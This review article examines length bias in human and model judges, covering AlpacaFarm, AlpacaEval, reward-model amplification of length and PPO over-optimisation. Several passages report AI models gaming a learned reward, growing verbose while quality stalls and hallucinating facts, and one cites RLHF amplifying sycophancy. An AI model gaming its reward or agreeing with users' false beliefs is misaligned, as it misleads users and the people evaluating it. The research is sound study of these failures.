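# Length bias in human and model judgments of response quality: AlpacaFarm and the studies that followed

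## What it means to say that judges favour longer answers

Developers often compare two language models by showing an annotator an answer from each to the same instruction and asking which is better. They use this method, called pairwise comparison, because tasks such as summarising, advising and explaining usually have no answer key. Annotators, whether people or language models, tend to pick the longer answer. This tendency, whatever its cause, is the length preference. Part of it may be justified, because a longer answer has room for more useful content. Length bias is the part that better content does not justify. Padding, or added text that contributes nothing new or useful, is the clearest case of length without content, but most long answers contain both padding and useful content.

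### From single choices to trained models

The annotator may be a paid worker, a member of the public or a model judge, which is a language model prompted to compare or score answers. The simplest summary of annotators' choices is the win rate, the share of comparisons in which they prefer a model's answer to that of a fixed reference model. A win rate of 50% means they prefer each model's answers equally often.

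When many systems meet in different pairings, evaluators usually fit a Bradley–Terry model. It gives each system i a strength sᵢ and sets

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(sᵢ − sⱼ))).

The probability of a win depends only on the difference in strength. A lead of 0 gives a 50% chance of winning, a lead of 0.5 gives 62% and a lead of 1 gives 73%. Fitting the model means finding the strengths that make the recorded wins and losses most probable. Since this is a form of logistic regression, an analyst can add further terms, such as the difference in length between the two answers.

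The same formula works for single answers. A reward model is a language model with an output layer that turns a prompt x and an answer y into one number, r(x, y). It learns from pairwise comparisons, and its training minimises

−log σ(r(x, preferred answer) − r(x, rejected answer)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)),

which pushes the score of the preferred answer above that of the other. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers then train a second model to write answers that get high scores from the reward model. They normally start from a model that has already learned from example answers (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT), and most early work used an algorithm named proximal policy optimization (PPO). Best-of-n is a simpler route that needs no further training: draw n answers and keep the one with the highest score. Either way, a length preference among the annotators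 can pass into the reward model and from there into the answers.

### Association, effect and bias

"Judges favour longer answers" can mean that longer answers win more often (an association), that lengthening an answer makes it win more often (a causal effect), or that the extra wins are undeserved (a bias). Longer answers could win more often without length having any effect, for example if more capable models happen to write longer answers. Even if lengthening an answer does make it win more often, the judges may not be biased, because the added text may improve the answer, as when a recipe gains a missing step.

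Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs of answers and picks the longer one 62 times, the same rate that AlpacaFarm, a 2023 Stanford project, measured among crowdworkers. At least three kinds of judge could have produced this count, so we can learn little about the judge from the count alone.

The content judge always picks the better answer, which is the longer one in 62 of the pairs. The length judge ignores content. It picks the longer answer in the 24 pairs where the difference in length is large enough to notice and chooses at random in the other 76, which gives the longer answer 38 more wins. If the longer answer is better in half of the pairs and the random choices split evenly, the longer answer is the worse one in 31 of its 62 wins. The mixed judge mostly goes by content. It picks the longer answer in all 55 pairs where that answer is better, and also in 7 of the other 45, where its length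 outweighs the shorter answer's better content.

| Judge | Longer answer is better | Its wins in those pairs | Its wins in the other pairs | All wins | Wins beyond what content justifies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content | 62 pairs | 62 | 0 of 38 | 62 | 0 |
| Length | 50 pairs | 31 | 31 of 50 | 62 | 12 |
| Mixed | 55 pairs | 55 | 7 of 45 | 62 | 7 |

An ordinary set of comparisons contains only the total. Filling in the other columns requires knowing which answer is better without relying on the judge. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) uses such labels to measure length bias as the judge's accuracy on pairs where the longer answer is right minus its accuracy on pairs where the shorter one is. The content judge scores 0, the length judge 24 points (62% minus 38%) and the mixed judge about 16 (100% minus 84%). The measure depends on the quality of its labels. If the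 "right" choices are themselves human preferences, the labels already include any length bias those humans have.

Papers use the term "length bias" in different senses. *BiasScope* (2026), which describes a system that searches for biases in model judges, gives a sample definition of it as a preference for longer or shorter text regardless of quality. Other papers often use the term for any tendency to pick longer answers.

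Evidence of an association is easy to collect because it requires only the judges' choices and the lengths of the answers. A careful analysis at least controls for some other differences between answers. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of model judges on medical questions, compares answers within the same question and judge and controls for the model that wrote each answer and its position in the list. On one question set, a doubling of length was associated with a rank 1.31 places better and a rubric score 0.59 higher. On a set of multi-turn conversations, the gain in rank ranged from 1.66 to 3.00 places. These associations are firm, but a medical answer twice as long may well contain more of the content that earns points on the rubric.

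To show that length affects a judgment, an experimenter has to change the length and hold everything else fixed. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) distinguish this causal effect from a naive estimate for reward models. Call an answer long (W = 1) or short (W = 0). The naive estimate is the average reward of the long answers minus that of the short ones, E[R | W = 1] − E[R | W = 0]. The causal effect is E[R(Y(1)) − R(Y(0))], where Y(1) and Y(0) are a long and a short version of the same answer, alike in everything else. As a check, they used a classifier that rates how positive a film review is, which should hardly depend on length. They ran it on several sets of reviews, increasing the share of long reviews that were positive from one set to the next. The naive estimate changed strongly across the sets, although the classifier stayed the same.

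Existing pairs of responses never differ in length alone, so Reber and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, create pairs by rewriting responses to be longer or shorter. Rewriting changes other things too. GPT-4o corrects typing errors, for instance, whatever the instruction. Reber and colleagues therefore had each rewrite rewritten again, back towards the original length, and compared the two rewritten texts so that the unintended changes common to both would cancel. This works if those changes do not depend on the direction of the rewrite and if their effect on the reward adds to that of length. On several leading reward models, this method gave a much smaller effect of length than the naive estimate, and Reber and colleagues suggest that length bias in such models may be mainly an artefact of naive evaluation. How widely this conclusion applies depends on the rewrites, because a model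 told to lengthen a text can add facts, examples or filler, and each addition tests something different. Reber and colleagues accept that some ambiguity of this kind is unavoidable.

A claim of bias also requires a view of what the added text is worth. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, builds that view into the test pairs. In 50 pairs, one answer is an expansion of the other, about 2.8 times as long but with no new facts, and the expected verdict is a tie. In 25 others, one answer is complete and the other breaks off early, so the longer one should win. A judge that goes by content should give these verdicts, while one that goes by length picks the longer answer in both sets. The truncated pairs help distinguish a judge that goes by content from one that simply prefers shorter text, since neither would favour the expansions. The sets are small, and the expected tie is disputable because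 a reader has some reason to prefer getting the same facts in little more than a third of the words.

### Summaries at equal length, 2020

The problem is older than the use of language models as judges. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes one of the first large applications of RLHF, carried out at OpenAI. The models summarised Reddit posts for which the posters had written their own summaries. The team kept only posts whose human summary was 24 to 48 tokens (words or pieces of words) long, partly to limit the influence of length. Hired labelers made about 65,000 comparisons between summaries. The team trained a reward model on these comparisons, then used its scores to train the summarising model with PPO.

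The labelers preferred the summaries of a model with 1.3 billion parameters to the human ones 61% of the time. A supervised model ten times its size managed 43%. But the models that had learned from feedback also wrote longer summaries, and the researchers wanted to know how much of the gain came from that. They fitted a logistic regression to the labelers' choices with two inputs, the identity of the models that wrote the summaries and the logarithm of the ratio of the two lengths. In the notation used above, this amounts to

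log-odds(A preferred to B) = s_A − s_B + b · log(length of A / length of B).

When the lengths are equal, the last term is zero, so the remaining terms estimate the preference at equal length. The correction lowered the preference for the feedback models over the human summaries by about 5%, but labelers would still have chosen the larger, 6.7-billion-parameter model about 65% of the time. Length explained roughly a third of the gap between that model and a supervised one of the same size.

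The correction for length was far larger on news articles. Labelers rated summaries from 1 to 7 and gave the first three sentences of an article 6.23 on average, compared with 5.54 for the published highlights that served as reference. The three sentences were about 50% longer than the highlights. Adjusting for this difference with a linear regression lowered their score to 5.68, which reduced their lead from 0.69 to 0.14.

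Stiennon and colleagues also looked at pairs in which both summaries came from the same model, so differences in skill between models could not explain the choice. Picking the longer summary matched an individual labeler's choice 54% to 57% of the time on Reddit posts and 62% of the time on news articles. These rates are modestly above the 50% expected by chance, but the labelers agreed with one another only 60% to 71% of the time.

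The study comes closest to testing for bias in an experiment with edited summaries. Labelers made small changes to improve existing summaries, and other labelers and the reward model then compared the versions. When the edit made the summary longer, the larger reward model and people each preferred the improved version 89% of the time. When the edit made it shorter, the reward model preferred it 66% of the time and people 76% (the main text has 63% and 76%). So the model undervalued improvements that shortened a summary, and did so more than the people whose choices it had learned from. People also preferred the improved version less often when it was shorter, but this may be because edits that add a missing fact are bigger improvements than edits that trim.

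The equal-length estimate still does not measure quality, because the regression removes the effect of everything that varies with length. In this task, that included coverage of the post, the quality on which the feedback models improved most. A correction can therefore remove deserved wins along with undeserved ones. A similar problem can arise in training. In *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), two methods that weaken the link between length and reward also lower overall accuracy and more than double the failures on prompts for which annotators want the longer response. Stiennon and colleagues treated length as a confounder but left open whether a shorter or longer summary is better, since that depends on how much a reader values brevity over coverage. Their instructions to labelers listed conciseness fifth among six criteria, in rough order of weight.

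The instructions given to labelers may strongly affect whether they favour longer answers. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), a follow-up, asked labelers to judge each summary against its own length budget. If one summary had a budget of 100 tokens and the other 200, they had to decide which had used its budget better. The study found no significant effect of length under this rule. It did not compare the two sets of instructions on the same summaries, so the change of task from forum posts to books may have contributed to this result.

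### Why it matters in practice

Needless length is a problem even if no leaderboard rewards it. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (Borisov, Gröger and colleagues, 2026) points out that it takes up the reader's time and effort, uses energy for each extra token, and raises the bill, since commercial providers usually charge by the token. The paper collects 304 prompts for which a short answer is enough and gives a minimal sufficient answer to each. When asked for the largest planet in the solar system, a model need only answer "Jupiter", but several recent models added its diameter, its mass and a list of facts. The paper counts only the characters beyond the minimal answer, because raw length would count necessary text as waste. Across 76 models, the typical excess varied by a factor of ten or more, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from 2023, was the tersest. Newer models tended to be wordier, but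 the correlation was weak (0.21). All the prompts were chosen to suit short answers, so the results do not carry over to questions that need a long answer.

Another problem arises when developers try to maximise the score. If longer answers win more comparisons, a developer can raise a model's win rate by making it write more, and that rise does not guarantee that the answers have improved. The 2020 summarisation study by Stiennon and colleagues contains an early example of a score that stopped tracking what it was meant to measure. They trained a series of models to optimise one of their earlier reward models more and more strongly. At first the labelers liked the summaries better, but then their preference fell while the preference predicted by the reward model kept rising. The researchers describe the summaries from an over-trained model as long, poor and full of oddities, though still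 roughly true to the post.

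## AlpacaFarm, May 2023: crowdworkers and simulated annotators compared

Human comparisons on the scale of OpenAI's summarisation experiments are slow and expensive to collect, and researchers who study this kind of training must also pay people to evaluate each new model. Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, tried to make such research cheap by using language models to simulate the annotators. To test this, they compared the models' choices with those of crowdworkers, and one comparison concerned length.

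### A stand-in for human annotators

AlpacaFarm is a set of tools for research on learning from pairwise comparisons. It contains simulated annotators (prompted language models that stand in for human annotators), an automatic evaluation that uses them to compute win rates, and working code for several training methods, including PPO and best-of-n. A researcher can develop a method on simulated comparisons and buy human comparisons only for the final run. A thousand comparisons for evaluation cost $300 from crowdworkers and $12 from the simulated annotators.

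Dubois and colleagues wanted simulated annotators whose choices would lead a researcher to the same conclusions about training methods as human choices would. They did not need the best possible judge of answers. The simulation therefore had to reproduce people's inconsistency and tastes in style as well as their judgments of quality. If people favoured longer answers, a simulator that did not would have been flawed.

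### How the simulated annotators worked

Of the 13 simulated annotators in the pool, five ran on GPT-4, four on ChatGPT and four on Davinci003, an older OpenAI model. Their prompts differed in the number of worked examples, the number of pairs judged at once and the format of the verdict. One GPT-4 prompt also included an explicit instruction to prefer long answers, and another an instruction to prefer short ones. The team sampled verdicts with some randomness, so an annotator could judge the same pair differently on two occasions. They also randomised the order of the two answers, because the models tended to pick whichever came first.

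A single GPT-4 prompt would have been simpler, and one such prompt agreed with the human majority slightly more often than the pool did (68% against 65%). But it was too consistent compared with human annotators. Dubois and colleagues measured how often one verdict differed from the majority of three others from the same kind of annotator. The rate was 35% for humans, 26% for the pool and only 10% for a GPT-4 prompt.

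This difference affected training. With human comparisons, optimising the reward model's score more strongly raised the win rate up to a point and then lowered it, much as in the summarisation study. With labels from the single GPT-4 prompt, the decline did not appear, so a researcher would have concluded that stronger optimisation is harmless. To reproduce the decline, the team flipped 25% of the pool's labels before training, the lowest rate that worked among those they tried. They did this by replacing half of the labels with coin tosses, which cut the cost to $6 per thousand. Half of the tosses matched the pool's label anyway, so 25% of all labels ended up flipped. For evaluation they used the pool without flips, since uniform noise does not change the ranking of models.

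### The crowdworkers and their instructions

The human annotators came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Thirty-four people took a qualification test of 25 comparisons on which most of the paper's five student authors had agreed. The team kept the 16 people who matched the authors' choices more than 70% of the time. During the main task, the team also compared each worker's choices with GPT-4's and dropped one person who agreed with GPT-4 only about half the time.

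Under AlpacaFarm's guideline, workers made the final decision about which response was better. The guideline included suggested questions about whether a response was helpful, accurate and written in natural language, and which response the worker preferred on aesthetic grounds. It did not mention length, and its closest remark was that repetitive text is unnatural. Unlike the labelers in the two summarisation studies, the workers had to decide for themselves how to weigh extra length.

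The worked examples in the guideline did not push workers toward longer or shorter responses. In one, the task is to paraphrase a question, and the longer response is right because the shorter one answers the question instead. In another, the shorter response is right because it follows the instruction more closely. The payment scheme may have influenced the workers' choices. They were paid $0.25 per pair, which the team expected to take at most a minute. Payment by the pair rewards quick decisions, and length is easier to see at a glance than accuracy. The study did not test whether the scheme had this effect.

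For evaluation, the team put together 805 instructions from five public collections:

| Collection | Instructions |
|---|---|
| Self-Instruct | 252 |
| Open Assistant | 188 |
| Koala | 156 |
| Anthropic's helpfulness data | 129 |
| Vicuna | 80 |

AlpacaFarm uses a mixture of instructions meant to resemble what visitors had typed into a public demo of Alpaca, an earlier Stanford model. The instructions are short, single requests, such as to discuss the causes of the Great Depression or to suggest toys for imaginative play. Annotators saw a model's answer next to one by Davinci003, the reference model.

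### Nearly the same rate

A simulator can agree with people on most pairs and still favor different styles, which would change the models trained on its choices. Dubois and colleagues therefore compared how often crowdworkers and simulated annotators preferred longer answers and answers with lists. Crowdworkers preferred the longer answer 62% of the time and simulated annotators 64%. For answers with lists, the figures were 69% for crowdworkers and 63% for simulated annotators.

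The team also measured how often an annotator matched the majority of three human verdicts on a pair. The simulated pool matched it 65% of the time and a fourth human 66%. Both rates are low, given that guessing would produce 50%, but the pool predicted the human majority about as well as one more crowdworker did.

The figures for lists are less reliable than those for length. The same group later released AlpacaEval, an evaluation tool built on AlpacaFarm's instructions and human data. Its documentation gives the crowdworkers' preference for lists as 61% and their preference for longer answers as 64%, with the length figure excluding pairs whose lengths differ by 30 characters or fewer. The human figure for lists differs by eight points between the two counts, so the six-point gap between humans and simulated annotators means little. Lists also tend to make an answer longer, so a preference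 for them is not evidence about style independent of length.

The flipped labels also complicate the comparison, because random flipping pulls the share of labels favouring the longer answer toward 50%. If the 64% describes the pool before flipping, the labels used for training favoured the longer answer only about 57% of the time. A reward model trained on them would have had a weaker length signal than one trained on the crowdworkers' choices. The direction of the preference would be the same, and Dubois and colleagues argue that such noise leaves the underlying preference unchanged.

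### What the match can and cannot show

The two answers in a pair could differ in content as well as length, so both rates are associations and don't show how much of the preference for longer answers is bias. The two groups might also have reached similar rates for different reasons. Crowdworkers may have chosen longer answers because they contained a fact that the shorter ones lacked, while the models responded to the amount of text, or the reverse.

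Equal rates also do not mean that the two groups chose the same answers. Suppose that two annotators judge the same pairs. Let h and s be the shares of pairs in which each picks the longer answer, and k the share in which both do. They both pick the shorter answer in 1 − h − s + k of the pairs, so their rate of agreement is

a = 1 − h − s + 2k.

Crowdworkers preferred the longer answer in 62% of pairs and simulated annotators in 64%. With these rates, the two could agree on anywhere from 26% to 98% of pairs, and independent choices would give 53% agreement. The reported agreement of 65% implies that both would pick the longer answer in 45.5% of pairs and the shorter one in 19.5%, and would disagree in the remaining 35%. The simulated annotators would therefore have rejected 16 or 17 of every 62 longer answers that people preferred. This estimate is rough, because the 65% measures agreement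 with the majority of three people and the 62% describes crowdworkers in general. Still, the overlap is well above what independent choices would produce and far from complete.

Simulated annotators and crowdworkers disagreed more about some models than others. Simulated annotators preferred GPT-4's answers to Davinci003's 79% of the time, compared with 70% for crowdworkers. For ChatGPT the figures were 61% and 53%. The simulated pool included annotators built on both models, and Dubois and colleagues found that simulated annotators favour answers from their own underlying model. The two groups can therefore have a similar overall preference for length and still differ in ways that affect particular comparisons.

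The match was also partly by design, since the team tuned the prompts to capture human stylistic preferences, among other things, and assembled the pool to match the bias and variance of human annotators. The most obvious example is the two GPT-4 annotators with instructions about length. If each followed its instruction on every pair, together they would pick the longer answer 50% of the time. The other 11 would then have to pick it about 66.5% of the time for the pool to reach 64%, assuming that all 13 judged equally often. The 64% figure therefore depends on the mixture of prompts.

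The documentation of AlpacaEval shows how much the prompt affects GPT-4's preference for longer answers. GPT-4 picked the longer answer 60% of the time with the best of AlpacaFarm's own prompts and 68% of the time with the prompt that the group later adopted for AlpacaEval. The rate was 74% with a prompt from LMSYS, the research group behind the Vicuna chatbot, which asks for a score from 1 to 10 for each answer. Humans picked the longer answer 64% of the time in the same comparison, so GPT-4 could appear less or more inclined towards length than people, depending on the prompt. This makes it hard to conclude from AlpacaFarm's result that language models naturally share human tastes.

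The human figure also has weaknesses. It comes from only a few workers. The paper gives their number as 16 where it describes recruitment and 13 where it discusses limitations, and dropping the worker who disagreed with GPT-4 would account for only one of the missing three. Even with many workers, the difference between 62% and 64% would be too small to interpret. A rate of 62% has a standard error of about 1.9 points in a sample of 650 pairs, the size of the set that AlpacaEval uses to measure agreement. The true uncertainty is larger if some workers care more about length than others. Dubois and colleagues also warn that their workers may not reflect broader human preferences.

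Finally, the answers were short. The team limited most models to 300 tokens and asked GPT-4 and ChatGPT to be brief so that the answers would be comparable. The model that wrote both answers in the training comparisons averaged 278 characters per answer on the evaluation set, or two or three sentences. If someone asks for the common causes of stress, a second or third sentence can add something useful. A preference for a 1,000-word answer over a 500-word one would be harder to explain this way, and AlpacaFarm has no data on answers of that length.

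### A rule that always picks the longer answer

AlpacaEval's table of automatic judges includes one that always picks the longer answer, regardless of content. It agrees with the crowdworkers' majority 62.2% of the time, compared with 57.3% for ChatGPT. A single crowdworker agrees with the majority of three others 65.7% of the time.

This rule's score is the share of pairs in which the majority preferred the longer answer, so it restates the same association. It is a useful baseline for the other judges. With h = 0.622, the equation above also gives estimates of how often each judge matched the majority when the majority chose the longer answer and when it chose the shorter one. In the table below, the first two columns of figures come from AlpacaEval and the last two are these estimates. The estimates are approximate because AlpacaEval measures a judge's preference for longer answers only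 in pairs whose lengths differ by more than 30 characters.

| Judge | Agrees with human majority | Picks the longer answer | Match when majority chose longer (estimate) | Match when majority chose shorter (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, AlpacaEval prompt | 69.2% | 68% | 80% | 52% |
| GPT-4, AlpacaFarm prompt | 66.4% | 60% | 71% | 58% |
| Single crowdworker | 65.7% | 64% | 74% | 52% |
| GPT-4, LMSYS prompt | 65.3% | 74% | 82% | 38% |
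| Davinci003 | 64.1% | 70% | 77% | 42% |
| Always the longer answer | 62.2% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| ChatGPT | 57.3% | 59% | 63% | 48% |

A rule that ignores content comes within four points of a person's agreement rate, but the comparison favors the rule. The rule is perfectly consistent, whereas people often disagree about close pairs, which lowers their agreement. Suppose each person has a 74% chance of picking the more popular answer on every pair. One person would then match the majority of three others 66% of the time, about the rate observed. Even someone who always picked the more popular answer would reach only 83%, because the majority of three people is sometimes wrong about what most people prefer. On these assumptions, the useful range of agreement rates is 50% to about 83%, and the best GPT-4 judge is only around the middle of it.

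The baseline weakens one argument for the simulator. A judge can get most of the way to 65% agreement by choosing the longer answer, so that rate is weaker evidence that the judge weighs answers much as people do. The overall rate also hides how much agreement depends on which answer is longer. GPT-4 with the LMSYS prompt agrees with the majority almost as often as a single crowdworker does, yet it agrees less often than chance when the majority chose the shorter answer. With AlpacaFarm's prompt, GPT-4 agrees less often when the majority chose the longer answer and more often when the majority chose the shorter one.

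Single crowdworkers also matched the majority only about half of the time when it favoured the shorter answer. Some of those majorities were probably close votes in which another three people would have chosen the longer answer, so the estimates do not prove that individual workers overlooked good short answers. They do show that agreement with crowdworkers is a poor test of whether a judge can recognise a good short answer.

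Length is much less successful at ranking whole models. AlpacaEval also compares each judge's ranking of nine models with the human ranking, using Spearman correlation, which equals 1 when two rankings are identical. The GPT-4 judge with the AlpacaEval prompt reaches 0.97, while the rule that picks the longer answer reaches only 0.27. Nine models are too few for a precise estimate, but the gap is large. The original LLaMA 7B model, which had no training in following instructions, helps explain it. Its answers averaged 950 characters, the longest in AlpacaFarm, but crowdworkers preferred them to those of Davinci003 just 6.5% of the time, so they did not reward length when the answer failed to do the task.

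### Why the authors left length uncorrected

Dubois and colleagues found the similar rates encouraging. If simulated annotators favor length and lists as people do, then models trained on simulated choices are trained toward much the same preferences as models trained on human choices, and will probably behave similarly. The ranking of training methods in simulation closely matched the ranking with human feedback, with a Spearman correlation of 0.98.

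This reasoning is sound for a simulator, because removing the length preference from the simulated annotators alone would have made them less like the people they replaced. It becomes a problem when the same annotators are used to decide which model is better. If human and simulated annotators both favour length, a method that gains wins by making answers longer will do well in both rankings, and a high correlation between the rankings does not show how many of its wins came from better answers.

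The group nevertheless applied the same argument to evaluation. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) explains that the original metric randomised the order of answers but did not control for length or style, because humans had shown similar biases on the data. That reason is sound if the goal is to predict which answers crowdworkers would choose, but it does not show that those answers were better.

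AlpacaFarm lists the preference for longer outputs among the crowdworkers' apparent biases. In the documentation of AlpacaEval, the same group goes further and suggests that the preference may reflect a limitation of its annotation pipeline more than a true human bias. After reading through the comparisons, the group had the impression that crowdworkers favoured style, including length and lists, over factual accuracy. It therefore advises against automatic judges that pick the longer answer more than about 70% of the time. The group's suspicion about the pipeline is plausible because the workers had an open-ended guideline and were paid by the pair, but testing it would require other people to judge the same pairs with more time or different instructions.

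The decision not to correct for length also relied on developers not tuning their models to suit the judge. Few had a reason to do so while AlpacaFarm was a research tool. After AlpacaEval became a public leaderboard, developers could raise their scores by making their models more verbose, and the group later added a correction for length.

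## What training on these preferences did to answers, 2023

Dubois and colleagues also trained models on the comparisons they had collected, and the models' answers became much longer. They started from SFT 10k, the model that had written the compared answers, which they had made by fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 10,000 example answers. Training it with PPO on human comparisons raised the average length of its answers from 278 to as much as 683 characters, although crowdworkers had preferred the longer answer only 62% of the time.

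### How a small preference grows

In a simplified case, a model writes long and short answers equally often, annotators prefer the long answer in 62% of pairs with one of each, and nothing else about the answers affects their choice. A reward model fitted to these choices scores long answers higher than short ones by log(0.62 / 0.38) = 0.49.

Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so a score gap of 0.05 would have the same effect as one of 0.49. The method returns a long answer whenever at least one of the n draws is long, which happens with probability 1 − 0.5ⁿ, or 94% for n = 4 and over 99.99% for n = 16.

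With PPO, the size of the gap matters. PPO maximises the score minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If it did this perfectly, the trained model's probability of writing answer y would be proportional to

(starting probability of y) · exp(β · r(x, y)),

where a larger β means a weaker penalty. In the example, training multiplies the odds of a long answer by (0.62 / 0.38)^β. At β = 1, the trained model writes long answers 62% of the time, which only reproduces the annotators' preference. At β = 5, the share is 92%. For PPO with human comparisons, Dubois and colleagues set the penalty coefficient to 0.02, which corresponds to β = 50, and the ideal solution would then contain almost no short answers. Their models performed best after only 40 to 80 training steps, so they probably stayed far from that solution.

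Real scores depend on many features at once. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive what happens in general. Their subject is sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with a user's false beliefs, but their theorems cover any bounded feature of an answer. Length qualifies, because developers cap it. Under best-of-n, the average of a feature g changes by

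n · Cov(g, Uⁿ⁻¹),

where U is the share of the starting model's answers that score no higher than the answer in question. When n is large, Uⁿ⁻¹ is close to zero for all but the highest-scoring answers. Average length therefore rises if long answers are overrepresented at the very top, even if length has little to do with the score elsewhere. Shapira and colleagues also tested the direction of the effect for sycophancy. Best-of-n made a model agree more on prompts where the reward model scored agreement higher on average, and less on prompts where it scored corrections higher.

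### Longer answers in AlpacaFarm

Average lengths in AlpacaFarm, in characters, followed this pattern:

| Method | Human feedback | Simulated feedback |
|---|---|---|
| SFT 10k (starting model) | 278 | 278 |
| Best-of-4 | 479 | 483 |
| Best-of-16 | 565 | 571 |
| Best-of-128 | 680 | 705 |
| PPO, 20 steps | – | 638 |
| PPO, 40 steps | 683 | – |
| PPO, 80 steps | 624 | 863 |
| PPO, 200 steps | 496 | – |

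Best-of-n produced answers of nearly the same length with human and simulated feedback, even though the simulation flipped some labels. This is expected in the simplified case, because the flips narrow the score gap without reversing it. PPO lengthened answers more with simulated feedback, where the penalty coefficient was ten times smaller, than with human feedback. With human feedback, length peaked early and then fell as optimisation continued.

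The text that training added could be false, as the answers to "Who made Berlin?" show. SFT 10k wrote a single sentence crediting the German people. The PPO model trained on human comparisons wrote a paragraph that covers real events, such as the city's growth under the Hohenzollern dynasty and its division after the Second World War, but calls Otto von Bismarck, the German chancellor, a mayor. The model trained on simulated comparisons wrote an even longer history in which "Tubal and Jabal tribes" arrive around 2300 BC and the Romans, who never held Berlin, conquer the city and rename it "Berlinium". Dubois and colleagues noted that such inventions persisted after training, and that it was "not clear to us" whether the trained models "improve on the more critical aspects such as faithfulness, knowledge".

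In *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization of RLHF*, Sun, Gupta and Iyyer (2023) measured the factual accuracy of the released AlpacaFarm models using FActScore, the share of a text's individual claims that a reference source supports. The score fell from 39.7% for SFT 10k to 34.5% for the PPO model, while average length roughly doubled. If both models make the same number of claims per word, the PPO model's answers contain about 1.8 times as many supported claims and 2.2 times as many unsupported ones. Whether that is an improvement depends on how well the reader can spot the false claims. Longer answers need not be less accurate, however. One of the group's own PPO models, for which they trained only a small set of added parameters, wrote answers about 40% longer than those of SFT 10k and scored 39.4%.

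### Did longer answers win?

The 7-billion-parameter PPO model trained on human comparisons beat the reference model, Davinci003, in 55.1% of crowdworkers' comparisons, up from 44.3% for SFT 10k. ChatGPT, a much stronger model, had a slightly lower win rate of 52.9%.

Dubois and colleagues had asked ChatGPT to keep its answers under 1,000 characters, and its answers averaged 333, about half the length of the PPO model's. They think this limit, combined with the annotators' length preference, probably explains the PPO model's lead among crowdworkers. They cite AlpacaEval, where ChatGPT without the limit won 89% of comparisons and the PPO model 44%. But AlpacaEval also uses a different judge, and AlpacaFarm's simulated annotators already ranked ChatGPT well above the PPO model with the limit in place (61.4% against 46.8%). The limit is a plausible reason why ChatGPT did not win clearly among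 crowdworkers, but the PPO model's lead there could also be chance, since each of the two win rates has a standard error of 1.7 points.

Across all the models, average length is a poor guide to how often crowdworkers preferred the answers:

| Model | Average length (characters) | Human win rate |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B, untuned | 951 | 6.5% |
| PPO, human feedback | 624–683 (40–80 steps) | 55.1% |
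| Best-of-16, human feedback | 565 | 51% |
| GPT-4 | 504 | 69.8% |
| Expert iteration | 458 | 45.7% |
| SFT 52k | 383 | 40.7% |
| ChatGPT | 333 | 52.9% |
| SFT 10k | 278 | 44.3% |

Untuned LLaMA is again the extreme case. GPT-4 won most often, although the team had asked it for answers under 500 characters. Expert iteration, which fine-tunes the SFT model on its own best-of-n answers, made answers 65% longer but raised the win rate by only 1.4 points.

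SFT 52k, which was trained on all the example answers instead of 10,000, wrote longer answers than SFT 10k, but crowdworkers preferred it less often. Simulated annotators more often preferred the model with longer answers, choosing SFT 52k 39.2% of the time and SFT 10k 36.7%. Both the human and simulated differences are small enough to be chance.

A stronger counterexample is the PPO model trained on simulated comparisons. Crowdworkers preferred its answers 43% of the time after 40 training steps, no more often than SFT 10k's. Its answers averaged 638 characters at 20 steps and 863 at 80, so at 40 they were probably more than twice as long as SFT 10k's. The PPO model trained on human comparisons wrote answers of roughly similar length and gained 11 points over SFT 10k. Something other than length must explain most of the difference between the two PPO models.

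### Splitting the reward gain

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, tried to measure how much of the improvement from RLHF comes from length. They trained reward models on three datasets, then used them to train LLaMA 7B models with PPO. WebGPT has general questions with long answers and human preference labels. Stack has technical questions from Stack Exchange, where the answer with more upvotes counts as preferred. RLCD has conversations in which a language model wrote both answers, one of them under a prompt designed to make it worse.

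| Setting | Comparisons | Longer answer preferred in the labels | Average length before PPO (tokens) | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 19,600 | 55.7% | 100 | 230 |
| Stack | 100,000 | 59.6% | 203 | 257 |
| RLCD | 40,000 | 63.1% | 59 | 94 |

The researchers sorted answers from before and after PPO into bins 20 tokens wide and, within each bin, subtracted the average reward before training from the average after it. They then averaged these differences, weighting each bin by its number of answers, to get the reward gain at equal length. The rest of the total gain comes from the shift towards longer answers. They did this for their standard PPO runs and for runs with a stronger penalty for diverging from the starting model.

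| Setting and penalty | Total reward gain | Gain at equal length | Share from the shift in length |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT, standard | 0.82 | 0.02 | 98% |
| WebGPT, stronger | 0.20 | 0.03 | 85% |
| Stack, standard | 0.89 | 0.48 | 47% |
| Stack, stronger | 0.67 | 0.37 | 44% |
| RLCD, standard | 0.94 | 0.25 | 73% |
| RLCD, stronger | 0.61 | 0.12 | 81% |

On WebGPT, the reward model gave answers of a given length almost the same score after training as before. On Stack, the gain at equal length was larger, partly because answers were already near the maximum length and had little room to grow. The reward model's scores may not match quality. Comparing answers of equal length also treats useful content that came with the extra length as an effect of length, as did the length correction in the 2020 summarisation study.

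### Why the reward models relied on length

The labels only slightly favoured longer answers, but the reward models' scores followed length closely. For sets of eight answers to the same prompt, the average correlation between length and score was 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack and 0.67 on RLCD. WebGPT had the weakest length preference in its labels but the strongest correlation in its reward model. Much of the amplification therefore happened before PPO began.

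To find the cause, Singhal and colleagues tracked the gap between the reward model's scores for the preferred and rejected answers in each pair during training. For most pairs, the gap stayed near zero, so the model learned little from them. When the model scored one answer much higher than the other, that answer was usually the longer one, whether or not the label favoured it. This is probably because differences in content were too varied or too subtle for these reward models to learn, while length was easy to learn. On held-out WebGPT pairs, the reward model's scores matched 61.5% of the labels, only about six percentage points more than a rule that always picks the longer answer. Reward models with 13 billion parameters were only slightly more accurate.

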